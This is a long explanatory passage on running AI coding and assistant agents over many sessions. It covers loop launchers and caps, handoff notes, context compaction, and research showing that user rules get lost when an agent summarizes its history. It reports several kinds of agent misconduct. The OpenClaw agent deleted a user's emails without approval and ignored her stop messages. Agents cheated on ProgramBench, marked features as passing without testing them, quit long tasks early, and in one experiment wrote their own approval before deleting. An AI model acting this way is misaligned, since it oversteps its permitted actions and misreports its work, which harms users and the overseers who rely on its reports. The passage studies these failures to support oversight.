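A launcher with limits on calls, money and time would start call $t+1$ only if

$$t < N, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i + \hat{c} \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tau < D$$

Here $N$ is the maximum number of calls, $c_i$ is the cost of call $i$, $\hat{c}$ is the most the next call could cost, $B$ is the budget, $\tau$ is the time since the start, and $D$ is the deadline.

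One of these limits can't replace another. Alberduris estimates that 200 self-messages would keep an agent working for 8 to 12 hours, but the number says little about the cost. In a session that only appends to its context, each call has to process everything before it. If each of $N$ calls adds $k$ tokens, the model reads this many in total:

$$k + 2k + \dots + Nk = \frac{kN(N+1)}{2}$$

If each call adds 1,000 tokens and includes all the earlier text, 200 calls produce 200,000 tokens of text, but the model processes 20.1 million. Reusing earlier computation reduces the work needed for the repeated text but doesn't eliminate it.

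Timing limits can also miss some of the ways an agent starts its next run. When the agent picks a time, *pi-loop* makes it wait at least one minute, which would allow at most 10,080 runs in seven days. But the agent can also write `LOOP: now` to run again as soon as it is idle, and j3ssie's documentation mentions no minimum delay for that command. Limiting the total number of runs therefore requires a separate cap.

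AutoGPT users can limit the number of steps the agent takes through either the launcher or the prompt. Setting `--continuous-limit` to 10 makes the program count the steps and stop the agent after ten. Users can instead write "Stop after ten steps" with the `--constraint` option, which adds the sentence to the prompt. This works only if the model keeps track of its steps and then stops. To do so, it needs both the instruction and a record of its steps in its context, and compaction could remove either or both.

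Even in a launcher, a cap on the number of rounds works only if code enforces it. LangChain's version of BabyAGI counts rounds and exits the loop when the count equals an optional maximum. Its version of AutoGPT has a code comment that reads "Discontinue if continuous limit is reached", but the line below it only adds one to a counter before the loop calls the model again.

Even a working cap covers only the calls that go through that launcher. When Alberduris wrote, Claude Code's built-in helper agents couldn't start other helpers. But the main agent could use an ordinary shell command, `claude -p`, to start another full copy of Claude Code, and that copy could do the same. A limit on helpers wouldn't count these copies, just as the AI Scientist's runner didn't count the relaunched scripts. To cover them all, the limit has to be set on something they share, such as the container they run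 in or the account billed for their model calls.

Reaching a limit can also leave a job half done. AutoGPT saves the agent's state when the agent stops, so a person can review what it did and resume it later. Cancelling work the agent has already delegated is a separate problem.

Caps can't enforce a rule that a single action can break, such as the complaint sorter's. AutoGPT users can enforce some rules of this kind by disabling a command. This works for "Don't contact anyone" but not for "Contact customers only when necessary", because the agent needs the email command and has to judge when to use it.

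## Coding agents restarted from files

In July 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a launcher with no limits at all. He called it Ralph, after the dim schoolboy Ralph Wiggum in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form it is one line of Bash, a common command language, which Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives as:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

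The line reads the file `PROMPT.md`, passes the text to the coding agent Claude Code, and repeats forever. Each time the agent stops, the loop starts a new *session* with an empty context and the same prompt. A session is a series of calls in which the agent reads files, edits code and runs tests.

The agent doesn't write its successor's prompt, so it can steer the successor only through the files it leaves behind. If $p$ is the prompt and $D_t$ is everything in the project folder when session $t$ begins, then

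$$D_{t+1} = f(p, D_t)$$

In Continuous Context Management, the scaffold puts the agent's memory into the next input. Ralph's one-line scaffold doesn't, so a note affects the next session only if that session opens the file containing it. Huntley therefore prompts every session to study the project's specifications and `fix_plan.md`, a prioritized list of missing features.

### Working with Ralph

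Huntley used the loop to build a programming language called CURSED. He lets the agent choose the most important item on the list, but normally allows only one item per session because results get worse as the context fills up. The main agent hands long searches to sub-agents, up to 500 at a time, but only one sub-agent may build and test the code.

The agent starts each session without the reasoning behind its earlier work. Huntley has it write down why each test exists, so that in a later session it can judge whether to fix or delete the test. The agent can also miss an existing feature when it searches the code, and build it again. To prevent this, Huntley adds a line to the prompt telling the agent not to assume that something is missing. He compares such lines to signs put up beside a playground slide after Ralph has fallen off.

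The fixed prompt alone doesn't keep the project on course. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, recalls Huntley describing "overbaking", in which a loop that runs too long adds things nobody wanted, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. Dex also had one loop write specifications for a productivity tool and, without reading them, had another loop build it. The result was poor, and the specifications were far from what Dex wanted.

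Loops seem to do better when the files contain a clear target. A hackathon team used the same technique overnight to port six existing codebases. According to *RepoMirror* (2026), the agents made about 1,100 commits (saved versions of the code) for roughly \$800, and the projects stayed within scope. A 103-word prompt worked better than a 1,500-word one. Each port had an original to match, whereas CURSED had only specifications that Huntley and the agent had written. One specification gave the same keyword two conflicting meanings, and Huntley didn't notice for a month.

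The loop also cannot detect when the work is finished. *We put a coding agent in a while loop* (2025), an online discussion of the porting experiment, quotes the team's report that agents with nothing left to port kept rewriting their to-do lists. One agent noticed that it was in an infinite loop and killed its own process.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes using the technique on a larger scale, with 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in loops for two weeks. In nearly 2,000 sessions, costing about \$10 each on average, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system. Each agent chose its own next task, usually the most obvious one. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, because an agent working alone will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it is the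 wrong one. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks on every commit. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by running a command that killed every Bash process.

### If the agent can edit the prompt

Nothing in Huntley's one-line script protects `PROMPT.md`. As with the prompt file in *pi-loop*, an agent that can edit the folder could change its successors' instructions. The scheme would then be

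$$(p_{t+1}, D_{t+1}) = f(p_t, D_t)$$

Suppose the prompt includes the line "run all the tests before every commit". Session 12 is held up by a failing test unrelated to its task, so it changes the line to "run the tests for the code you changed". If sessions couldn't edit the prompt, session 13 would run all the tests and find the failure. Instead, it and every later session follow the weaker rule, and nothing in their input suggests that a stronger one existed. The old wording may survive in the project's history, but no session has a reason to look for it.

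Some working designs already allow part of this. Huntley's agents may update `AGENT.md`, which explains how to build and run the project, and may also correct inconsistencies in the specifications. An agent that found the doubly defined keyword could therefore have decided for itself what the language should mean. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, recommends keeping a project's instructions in `CLAUDE.md`, a file that Claude Code holds in its context and can edit as it learns. The agent then doesn't have to rediscover the right build command in every session. But the same file may contain the goal and rules such as never committing code that breaks a passing test, and the agent could edit those too. It would be safer to put the goal and standing rules in a file that the agent can only read, and let it edit a separate file of practical advice.

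Huntley steers the agent mainly by deleting. He watches the to-do list "like a hawk", often throws it away, and runs a planning prompt that compares the code with the specifications and writes a new list. This works because the agent can reconstruct the list from other files, but it couldn't recover a rule or the reason an earlier attempt failed if these were recorded only in the list. When a session leaves the code broken, Huntley either writes new prompts to rescue it or returns to the last commit with `git reset --hard`. Git can undo a session's changes to the code, but not actions outside it, such as sending an email.

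### A first session that prepares the others

Anthropic's engineers looked for a more orderly version of the loop. In November 2025, their *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reported that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, couldn't build a production-quality web app from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai".

The agent failed in two ways. It often tried to build the whole app at once and ran out of context with a feature half written and no notes. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the app to work again. Later in a project, the agent would start a session, see that much of the app already worked, and declare the job finished.

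The engineers responded by giving the first session a different prompt from all the others. This *initializer* writes a script that starts the app, a progress file, and a list of features, then makes the first commit. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 entries. Each described something a user can do and the steps for checking it, and began with its `passes` field set to `false`.

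Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic staff, set out what every later session does:

1. It finds its working folder and reads the progress file.
2. It starts the app and runs a quick test to confirm that the app still works.
3. It picks one feature that doesn't yet pass.
4. It builds the feature and tries it in a browser.
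5. If the feature works, it commits the code and changes `passes` to `true`.
6. If any features remain, the scaffold starts a new session with an empty context.

Working on one feature at a time makes a session less likely to run out of context partway through a feature. The list helps prevent the agent from declaring the app finished too early, because an app that looks nearly complete still has 60 entries marked `false`. The procedure is slow, though. The notes for a demonstration version on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, give 5 to 15 minutes per coding session, so 200 features at one per session would take between 17 and 50 hours.

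The agent still grades its own work. Anthropic's team stored the list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text, but an agent can still change `false` to `true` without running a test. A later set of examples from Anthropic partly addresses this problem. SourcePulse's *cwc-long-running-agents* describes a setup in which every task counts as failed until the agent produces evidence, and small programs outside the model block the agent from recording a success without it.

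The list also gives the first session great influence over the rest, because that session turns one sentence from a person into hundreds of requirements that all later sessions work towards. Wilson said that the initializer's mistaken design decisions also constrained later sessions. A person can therefore correct the course with little rework by reading the list before the second session starts.

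### A builder and a separate judge

In 2026 Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran described a successor to this design in *Harness design for long-running application development*. It addresses a problem that the feature list had left alone, which is that agents praise their own work confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The new design has three agents:

- The *planner* expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It says little about technical details, because a mistake there would spread through everything built afterwards.
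- The *builder* writes the app, at first in "sprints" of one feature each.
- The *evaluator* opens the running app in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the builder gets a list of faults.

Before each sprint, the builder proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator objects until they agree on a "sprint contract". They communicate through files, so a person can read the contract too. One sprint, for a level editor, had 27 criteria.

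Separating the roles wasn't enough. Early evaluators found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read their logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with, and rewrote the prompt over several rounds. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of itself. What the evaluator inherits also affects its judgement. Prabaker's team tried showing it the builder's record of its work but preferred a structured handoff, because the builder's reasoning can pass on its misplaced confidence. *Sequential subagents*, from a UT Austin course, similarly warns that a fresh context makes a new agent independent only if its role and evidence have clear limits.

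Rajasekaran compared the three agents with a single agent, using Opus 4.5 and a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games ignored the keyboard. The three agents planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game that he could play, although he got stuck at a wall too high to jump. Prabaker and Wilson say this run cost about \$200 and took about six hours. Rajasekaran says it cost over 20 times as much as the single agent's run, which therefore cost less than \$10. Each setup was run only once, so the comparison can't show how often the extra money buys a working program, or whether a single agent with \$200 to spend would have found the keyboard fault.

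With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and ran the evaluator only after the builder had finished. Building a music production program took about four hours and \$124, and the builder worked coherently for more than two of those hours. The evaluator still found several controls that didn't work, such as a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator couldn't judge the music, because Claude can't hear. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is close to the limit of what the builder can do alone.

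### Why Anthropic stopped restarting

The earlier design restarted the agent partly to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up its work early as its context filled. The model apparently did this because it believed it was about to run out of space, and Anthropic's engineers call the behavior "context anxiety". Restarting with a handoff note fixed the problem, but compaction didn't, since the model carried on in a shortened version of the same conversation.

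When the engineers ran the same scaffold with Opus 4.5, sessions no longer ended early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the restarts had become "dead weight", and Rajasekaran replaced them with one continuous session and automatic compaction. Prabaker dates the change to the next model, Opus 4.6, but the two written accounts agree on Opus 4.5 and are probably right.

Mishra-Sharma, working with Opus 4.6 on a program that models the early universe, mentions that agents still sometimes find an excuse to leave a long task unfinished, such as the late hour. Mishra-Sharma suggests using Anthropic's version of Ralph, which asks the agent whether it has really finished, up to 20 times in the example given. The agent can end the loop sooner by writing "DONE".

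Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* plug-in uses a Stop hook, like Alberduris's self-message tool, to send the same prompt again in the same session, so despite its name it doesn't restart anything. Dex objects that this misses the purpose of Ralph, which is to divide the work into small pieces with a separate context for each, not simply to keep going. Sending the prompt again helps when an agent gives up too soon, and starting with an empty context helps when an agent's work gets worse as its history grows.

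### Restart or compaction?

Compaction gives better continuity than a restart because the agent keeps a version of its whole conversation, including things nobody wrote in a file. After a restart, the new session has only the prompt and the files, and agents in Carlini's project spent a lot of time orienting themselves. But a restart also clears away the old session's confusion, while a summary can carry a mistaken belief forward. Prabaker and Wilson also warn that summaries lose information and can drift.

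The costs depend on how much text each fresh start has to load. The 200-call agent that never shortened its context had to read 20.1 million tokens. Now divide the same work, at 1,000 new tokens per call, into ten stretches of 20 calls, each starting with $s$ tokens of text from before:

$$10\left(20s + 1000 \cdot \frac{20 \cdot 21}{2}\right)$$

If compaction leaves a summary of 5,000 tokens, the total is 3.1 million. If a restarted agent loads 20,000 tokens of specifications and notes, the total is 6.1 million, plus the tokens it uses to find its place. An agent using either method reads far less than one that keeps everything, though discounts for repeated text narrow the gap in cost. Huntley accepts the waste of reloading the specifications because every session then starts from the same known text. Rajasekaran's scaffold also regularly reloads the original specification for the builder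 and the evaluator, but without restarting.

The clearest advantage of restarting is that a person can read the handoff file, correct it and compare it with yesterday's version before the next session begins. A programmer blogging at slhck.info (2026) prefers written handoffs to "invisible" compaction. In Codex, as Bolin explained, part of the compacted history is encrypted. A scaffold that uses compaction can make its history easier to inspect by keeping a full record. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a log outside the model's context stores every event, and the agent can fetch any stretch of it after compaction. A person can read such a log to find out what the agent did, but still has to work out which parts of it are currently in the agent's context.

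A readable file helps people oversee an agent only if someone has time to read it. Huntley's loop starts the next session immediately. Dex now runs this kind of loop on existing code once a night and merges one small change each morning, so a person can check the work between sessions. Mishra-Sharma followed several days of work by reading the agent's commits on a phone, sometimes while queuing for coffee. That was enough to see progress and occasionally step in, but the agent had sometimes spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted immediately.

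### Two notes on the same unfinished feature

How well a restarted agent continues the work depends on its handoff note. Prabaker recommends keeping an up-to-date description of the project and a dated log of what the agent tried, which bugs the evaluator found, and whether each fix worked. Mishra-Sharma stresses recording failed approaches, because later sessions will otherwise try them again.

Suppose an agent is adding a way for users to reset a forgotten password. The page for requesting a reset works, but every reset link appears to have expired, and the agent hasn't yet written the code that sends the email. During the session, the user told it not to email real addresses. The context is nearly full, and the agent leaves this note:

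> Password reset is mostly done. The request page and the links are in place. There was a problem with links expiring, but I increased the time limit, so it should be fine now. The next steps are to finish the email part, tidy the page, and then start on user profiles.

A better note on the same work would be:

> Password reset (feature 41) is NOT finished. Leave "passes" as false.
> Works: the request page creates a link. I checked this in the browser.
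> Broken: every link shows as expired. `npm test reset` gives 3 passed, 1 failed.
> Tried: raising the time limit from 1 hour to 24. The result didn't change, so I put it back.
> Possible cause, not checked: we save the expiry time in seconds, but the page may compare it with a clock in milliseconds.
> Not started: sending the email.
> The user said: "Don't email real addresses. Use the test inbox."
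> Next: check the units, fix the link, rerun the tests. Don't start another feature.

The first note sounds like normal progress. A session that reads it will probably leave the links alone and write the email code, and may test that code by emailing real customers. If it tries a link, it will find the fault but won't know that a longer time limit has already failed. The feature list still has `false` for this feature, so a careful session would notice that the list and the note disagree, though a hurried one might just change the list to match the note.

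The reader of the second note can repeat the test in a minute and has one specific idea to check. The words "not checked" are important because the idea may be wrong and can bias the reader. An overseer can also run the command in the note and compare the result.

The user's rule is in the note because the user gave it after the prompt file was written. The session after next will receive it only if the next agent copies it into its own note. Agents that summarize their own history often lose such rules, so the user would do better to add this one to `PROMPT.md`, which every later session receives in full.

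## The deleted inbox: rules lost when an agent summarizes its own history

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an AI agent in a chat message to wait for her approval before touching her email. The agent then deleted emails in bulk without asking. According to Yue, it had lost her instruction when it summarized its history.

### An instruction to wait

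The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that Yue ran on a Mac mini and instructed over WhatsApp. She had used it on a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

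One of the agent's commands included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all its processes.

The weeks of success were little evidence of how the agent would handle the real inbox. The small inbox she had tested it on probably fit in the context without compaction, so her rule would have stayed in every input.

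Yue's stop messages may have failed because OpenClaw treated them as ordinary conversation. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw had a built-in command for a plain "stop". Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that" to the recognized stop commands, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). A command still works only if it is the whole message. A stop order must also reach every successor that the agent has started.

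Accounts of the damage vary. In its apology, the agent mentioned trashing or archiving hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that the researcher Kate Crawford told a conference audience in March that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

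The cause is less certain than most retellings suggest. The screenshot Yue posted shows the chat but not the summary that supposedly left out her rule. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one. The agent's reply also conflicts with the explanation that the summary dropped her rule. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. That reply is weak evidence because her question had just mentioned the instruction, and a model can give that answer whether or not the rule was in its context ten minutes earlier.

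### Re-creating the incident

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether what Yue described could happen. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a simulated inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the scaffold compacted the history once it passed 100,000. The researchers used OpenClaw's summary prompt, which includes a heading for the user's constraints and preferences.

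They produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, using messages such as "Keep going" that did not authorize any deletion. In the resulting 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

The summary still contained the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lacked the rule (37%). Each summary was used in five sessions, so the comparison covers only 20 summaries, but it fits Yue's explanation well.

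Wang and colleagues then repeated the continuations with the rule restated in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Losing the rule therefore explains much, but not all, of the misbehaviour in this experiment.

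### One compaction, seven models

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect across seven models from different developers. In each run, an agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some harmless turns, it gets a request that it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks whether the agent's tool call breaks the rule, so no one has to judge the wording of its reply.

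Let $H$ be the history, including the rule, $C(H)$ the compacted version, and $r$ the final request. If $v$ is the probability that the agent breaks the rule, the effect of compaction is

$$\Delta = v(C(H) \oplus r) - v(H \oplus r)$$

With the full history, no model broke a rule. After the history was compacted into a summary once, the models broke rules in 30% of runs on average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, and GLM-5.1 in none. Three AI judges rescored 81 of the compacted runs by majority vote. The agent broke the rule in 40% of the runs where the summary omitted it and in none where the summary kept it.

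Chen also suggests that stating a rule and then losing it in compaction can be worse than never stating it. DeepSeek broke rules in 16 of 27 compacted runs (59%) and in 10 of 27 runs where it never received a rule (37%). With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance.

GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary with the rule removed, but never when the same summary included the rule, so the shorter history wasn't the problem in itself.

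Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules that a company might set for itself, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write in English, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have already learned in training to refuse many requests that would violate these norms, and compaction doesn't change their weights. A test that used only obvious safety rules would therefore miss most of the effect.

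To find out whether the model that writes the summary or the model that acts on it was responsible, Chen had three models do each job in every combination. These are the shares of runs with a violation, on the five company rules:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

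The choice of summarizer affected the violation rate more than the choice of agent. Averaged across the three agents, the rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged across the three summarizers, it ranged from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek. GLM had looked like a well-behaved agent, but it broke the rules in 53% of runs when it worked from another model's summary. A developer who tests an agent and later switches to a cheaper model for its summaries therefore hasn't tested the combination that will run.

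Chen's summaries were deliberately short. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few developers would set a 15-word limit, but working agents also summarize much longer histories, so a summary of normal length can compress the history just as heavily.

### Do 17% of rules survive, or 81%?

Wang and colleagues also measured on a larger scale how often rules survive compaction. They wrote 15 *side constraints*, their term for rules that govern how an agent works without changing its task, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They added each rule to the first message of 150 long histories, made from ordinary chats, sessions with tools and research sessions, and then compacted the histories. On average, 17% of the rules survived.

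Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a far higher survival rate in real work. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 coding-agent sessions, and 81% of them survived in the next summary.

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. More than a third of the 269 constraints describe a feature to build, and the summaries lost only 6% of those. An agent partway through building something has good reason to record what it is building. The summaries lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could change or do. These two groups are the closest match to Wang's side constraints, so the fairer comparison is between 17% and the roughly 64% that the summaries kept.

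The summarizers also differed. The real sessions came from Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's models. Wang's 17% is an average over eight ways of compacting, two of which don't ask a language model for a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes words that a small model rates as unimportant. Both lost nearly every rule. Leaving them out raises the average only to 23%, because open models wrote most of the other summaries and kept just 9% of the rules. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%.

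An agent is also more likely to keep a rule stated closer to the summary. Wang and colleagues stated each rule once, at the start, and followed it with at least 100,000 tokens of other material. In one setting, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message before compaction. Users in real sessions can state rules at any point, including just before the summary.

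The material that follows a rule also affects whether the rule survives summarization. Wang's chat histories join about 128 separate conversations on average, so a rule from the first has little to do with the last. GPT-5.4-mini, with OpenClaw's summary prompt, kept 98% of the rules in research sessions and 7% in these chats. Real users don't talk quite like that, but artificial histories can't fully explain the losses. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in requests to fix software, and the best of their open summarizers kept 29%.

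Finally, Wang's judge counted a rule as surviving only if the summary stated it as an instruction, while Salle's also counted a rule that the summary clearly implied. When Salle and colleagues used a second model as the judge, their figure fell from 81% to 75.5%.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. Neither percentage is the chance that a given rule will survive. Yue's rule was more like Wang's than like the typical constraint in Salle's sample, since it limited the agent's actions and came before a large volume of email.

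### After ten summaries

A long task may involve many compactions. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that one summary leaves out can't easily return. Salle and colleagues followed this process in ProgramBench, a test in which an agent must rebuild a program it can run but whose code it can't read. The prompt has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation.

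The rules appear once, in the first message. The scaffold doesn't repeat them, but it does prompt the agent to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist" in its summaries. A judge model read every summary and counted the missing rules. Its judgments closely matched those of a person who checked 110 summaries, and most of its errors understated the loss.

The first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, or about 31%. If every later summary lost each surviving rule at the same rate $q = 0.92/3$, the expected number missing after $n$ summaries would be

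$$3\left(1-(1-q)^n\right)$$

| Summary | Missing at a constant rate | Missing in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10th | 2.92 | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.99 | 2.41 |
| 30th | 3.00 | 2.65 |

About one rule in three survived to the tenth summary. Almost none would have if every summary had lost rules at the same rate as the first. The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 after the first summary to 1.93 after the tenth, which means each later summary lost only about 7% of the remaining rules. The last row is less reliable because few runs went past the 28th compaction.

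One likely reason is that the average combines very different models. Across all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 and never all three. In a mixture like this, the average loss slows down even if each model keeps losing surviving rules at the same rate. Suppose each summary drops each surviving rule 55% of the time in half the runs and 5% of the time in the other half. The first summaries leave out 0.9 rules on average. By the tenth, the high-loss runs have lost nearly all their rules, but the low-loss runs still have 60% of theirs. The average is then 2.1 missing rules, close to what Salle and colleagues observed.

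At the study's lowest threshold, runs averaged about 5 compactions with Opus 4.6, 15 with GPT-5.4 and 28 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The later averages in the table therefore probably come mostly from the two GPT models, which lose more rules. This would raise the later averages, so a single run may lose rules even more slowly than the table suggests.

A rule may also be more likely to survive once a summary contains it, because the first summarizer has to find the rule in a very long history, whereas the next one can copy it from a short list. And a few lost rules may reappear in later summaries. The judge looked at each summary separately and counted a line such as "No internet access" as the rule, so an agent could have restored that rule by noting that a download had failed. Salle and colleagues don't test either explanation.

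Chen ran a related test in which violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Losing every rule would not explain a rate that high in the main experiment, where agents that had never received a rule broke it in 47% of runs. The repeated test must have used models or tasks that made the forbidden action more likely, so its 78% can't be treated as a continuation of the 30% from one round.

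### Why the scores hardly move

A developer who looks only at benchmark scores could miss this problem. Salle and colleagues varied how often each agent summarized its history by setting the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Scores stayed much the same for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, did worse when it summarized more often on one benchmark, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

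Agents on these benchmarks keep their progress in files. If a summary leaves out which functions an agent has written, the agent can check the code, but it can't recover a rule such as "don't use the internet" that way. The score also counts only passed tests, so an agent that copies the original program may score very well.

### Did the lost rules cause the cheating?

Agents did cheat on ProgramBench, and it would be natural to blame compaction. Salle and colleagues write that the cheating began before the first compaction, which would rule that out. Their detailed counts support this for Opus 4.6 but not for the GPT models. The table shows when each rule-breaking run on two of the programs first broke a rule:

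| First violation | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any compaction | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| After compaction, with the rule in the latest summary | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| After compaction, with the rule missing | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Opus usually broke a rule within about the first 30 of some 1,400 steps, while the full instructions were still in its context, so lost rules can't have started the rule-breaking in those runs. The GPT models mostly cheated after a summary had left the rule out, but their summaries left out most rules nearly every time, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the omission caused the cheating.

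It is better to compare what agents did between one compaction and the next. In runs with no violations before the first compaction, agents broke rules that the latest summary had left out in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and rules it had kept in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 missing constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 surviving ones (19%). Chance could explain both differences. The violations might also have caused the omissions, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason to repeat the rule against it.

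Chen found a far stronger link, 40% against 0%, because every run ended with a request to do the forbidden thing. Most work doesn't include such a request, and half of the missing constraints in the real sessions never came up again. The harm from a lost rule depends on whether the task later gives the agent a reason to break it. Yue's task gave it one immediately, because the obvious next step for an agent with a list of emails to delete and no instruction to wait is to delete them.

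### Putting the rules back

As with the complaint sorter, the simplest remedy is for the scaffold to keep the rules outside the history and add them, word for word, after every compaction. Chen calls this "Constraint Pinning". It added about 47 tokens and returned violations after compaction to 0% in all seven models. They stayed at 0% in a smaller test that placed the relevant rule among 15 others. The agents completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

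Re-inserting a rule can even work better than never compacting. In one of Wang's tests, gpt-oss-120b had to write its own reply or tool call in situations where one of six rules applied. Leaving out unclear replies, it complied in these shares of cases:

| What the model could see | Complied |
|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 28% |
| Full history, rule in the first message | 73% |
| Compacted history | 32% |
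| Compacted history, rule added at the end | 99.7% |

The model follows a rule at the start of a 100,000-token context less reliably than one it has just read. In this test, though, the rule came immediately before the request. In the simulated inbox, the agent kept working for many turns after the reminder and still deleted emails in 13% of sessions.

Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to build the list of rules. It read each user message as it arrived and recorded any instruction meant to last. The list contained between 90% and 95% of the rules, depending on the type of session. The model did worst on rules about what the agent may do, such as a ban on sending messages, and missed 17% of those in the chats.

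Explicitly instructing the summarizer to preserve every lasting rule helps less. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction, the share of rules gpt-oss-120b kept on the chat histories rose from 1% to 25%. Users can make a rule slightly more likely to be kept by marking it as important or repeating it, but the benefit of repetition levels off after about 30 mentions.

A user can also put a rule somewhere that the scaffold reloads. In Chen's tests, compaction did not affect rules in the system message, which the scaffold kept intact. It raised violations by 50 points for a rule in a user's message and by 45 for one in a memory entry that was part of the history. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reloads the `CLAUDE.md` file in a project's main folder after compaction, but summarizes rules from `CLAUDE.md` files in subfolders along with everything else. After deleting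 Yue's emails, OpenClaw wrote her rule into its `MEMORY.md` file, which also survives compaction. Restarting from files avoids the summary, but keeps a rule only if one of those files contains it.

All these methods only remind the agent of a rule, and the agent can still break it. Wang's simulated inbox carried out every delete command without checking for approval, so the agent's instructions were the only safeguard. If OpenClaw's software had held each deletion until Yue confirmed it, losing the rule would have led only to unwanted confirmation requests on her phone.

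## Drift inherited from an earlier agent's record

An agent can also drift while every instruction is still in its context. Its input usually includes a record of what it or an earlier agent has done, and it may continue that behaviour instead of following its instructions. Checking the context for missing instructions would not detect this kind of drift.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this kind of drift in a simulated stock market where a language model manages a portfolio for a fictional firm. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of the model's context, sets its goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock serves one goal or the other. At each step, which represents one quarter, the agent reads the latest prices and then buys and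 sells.

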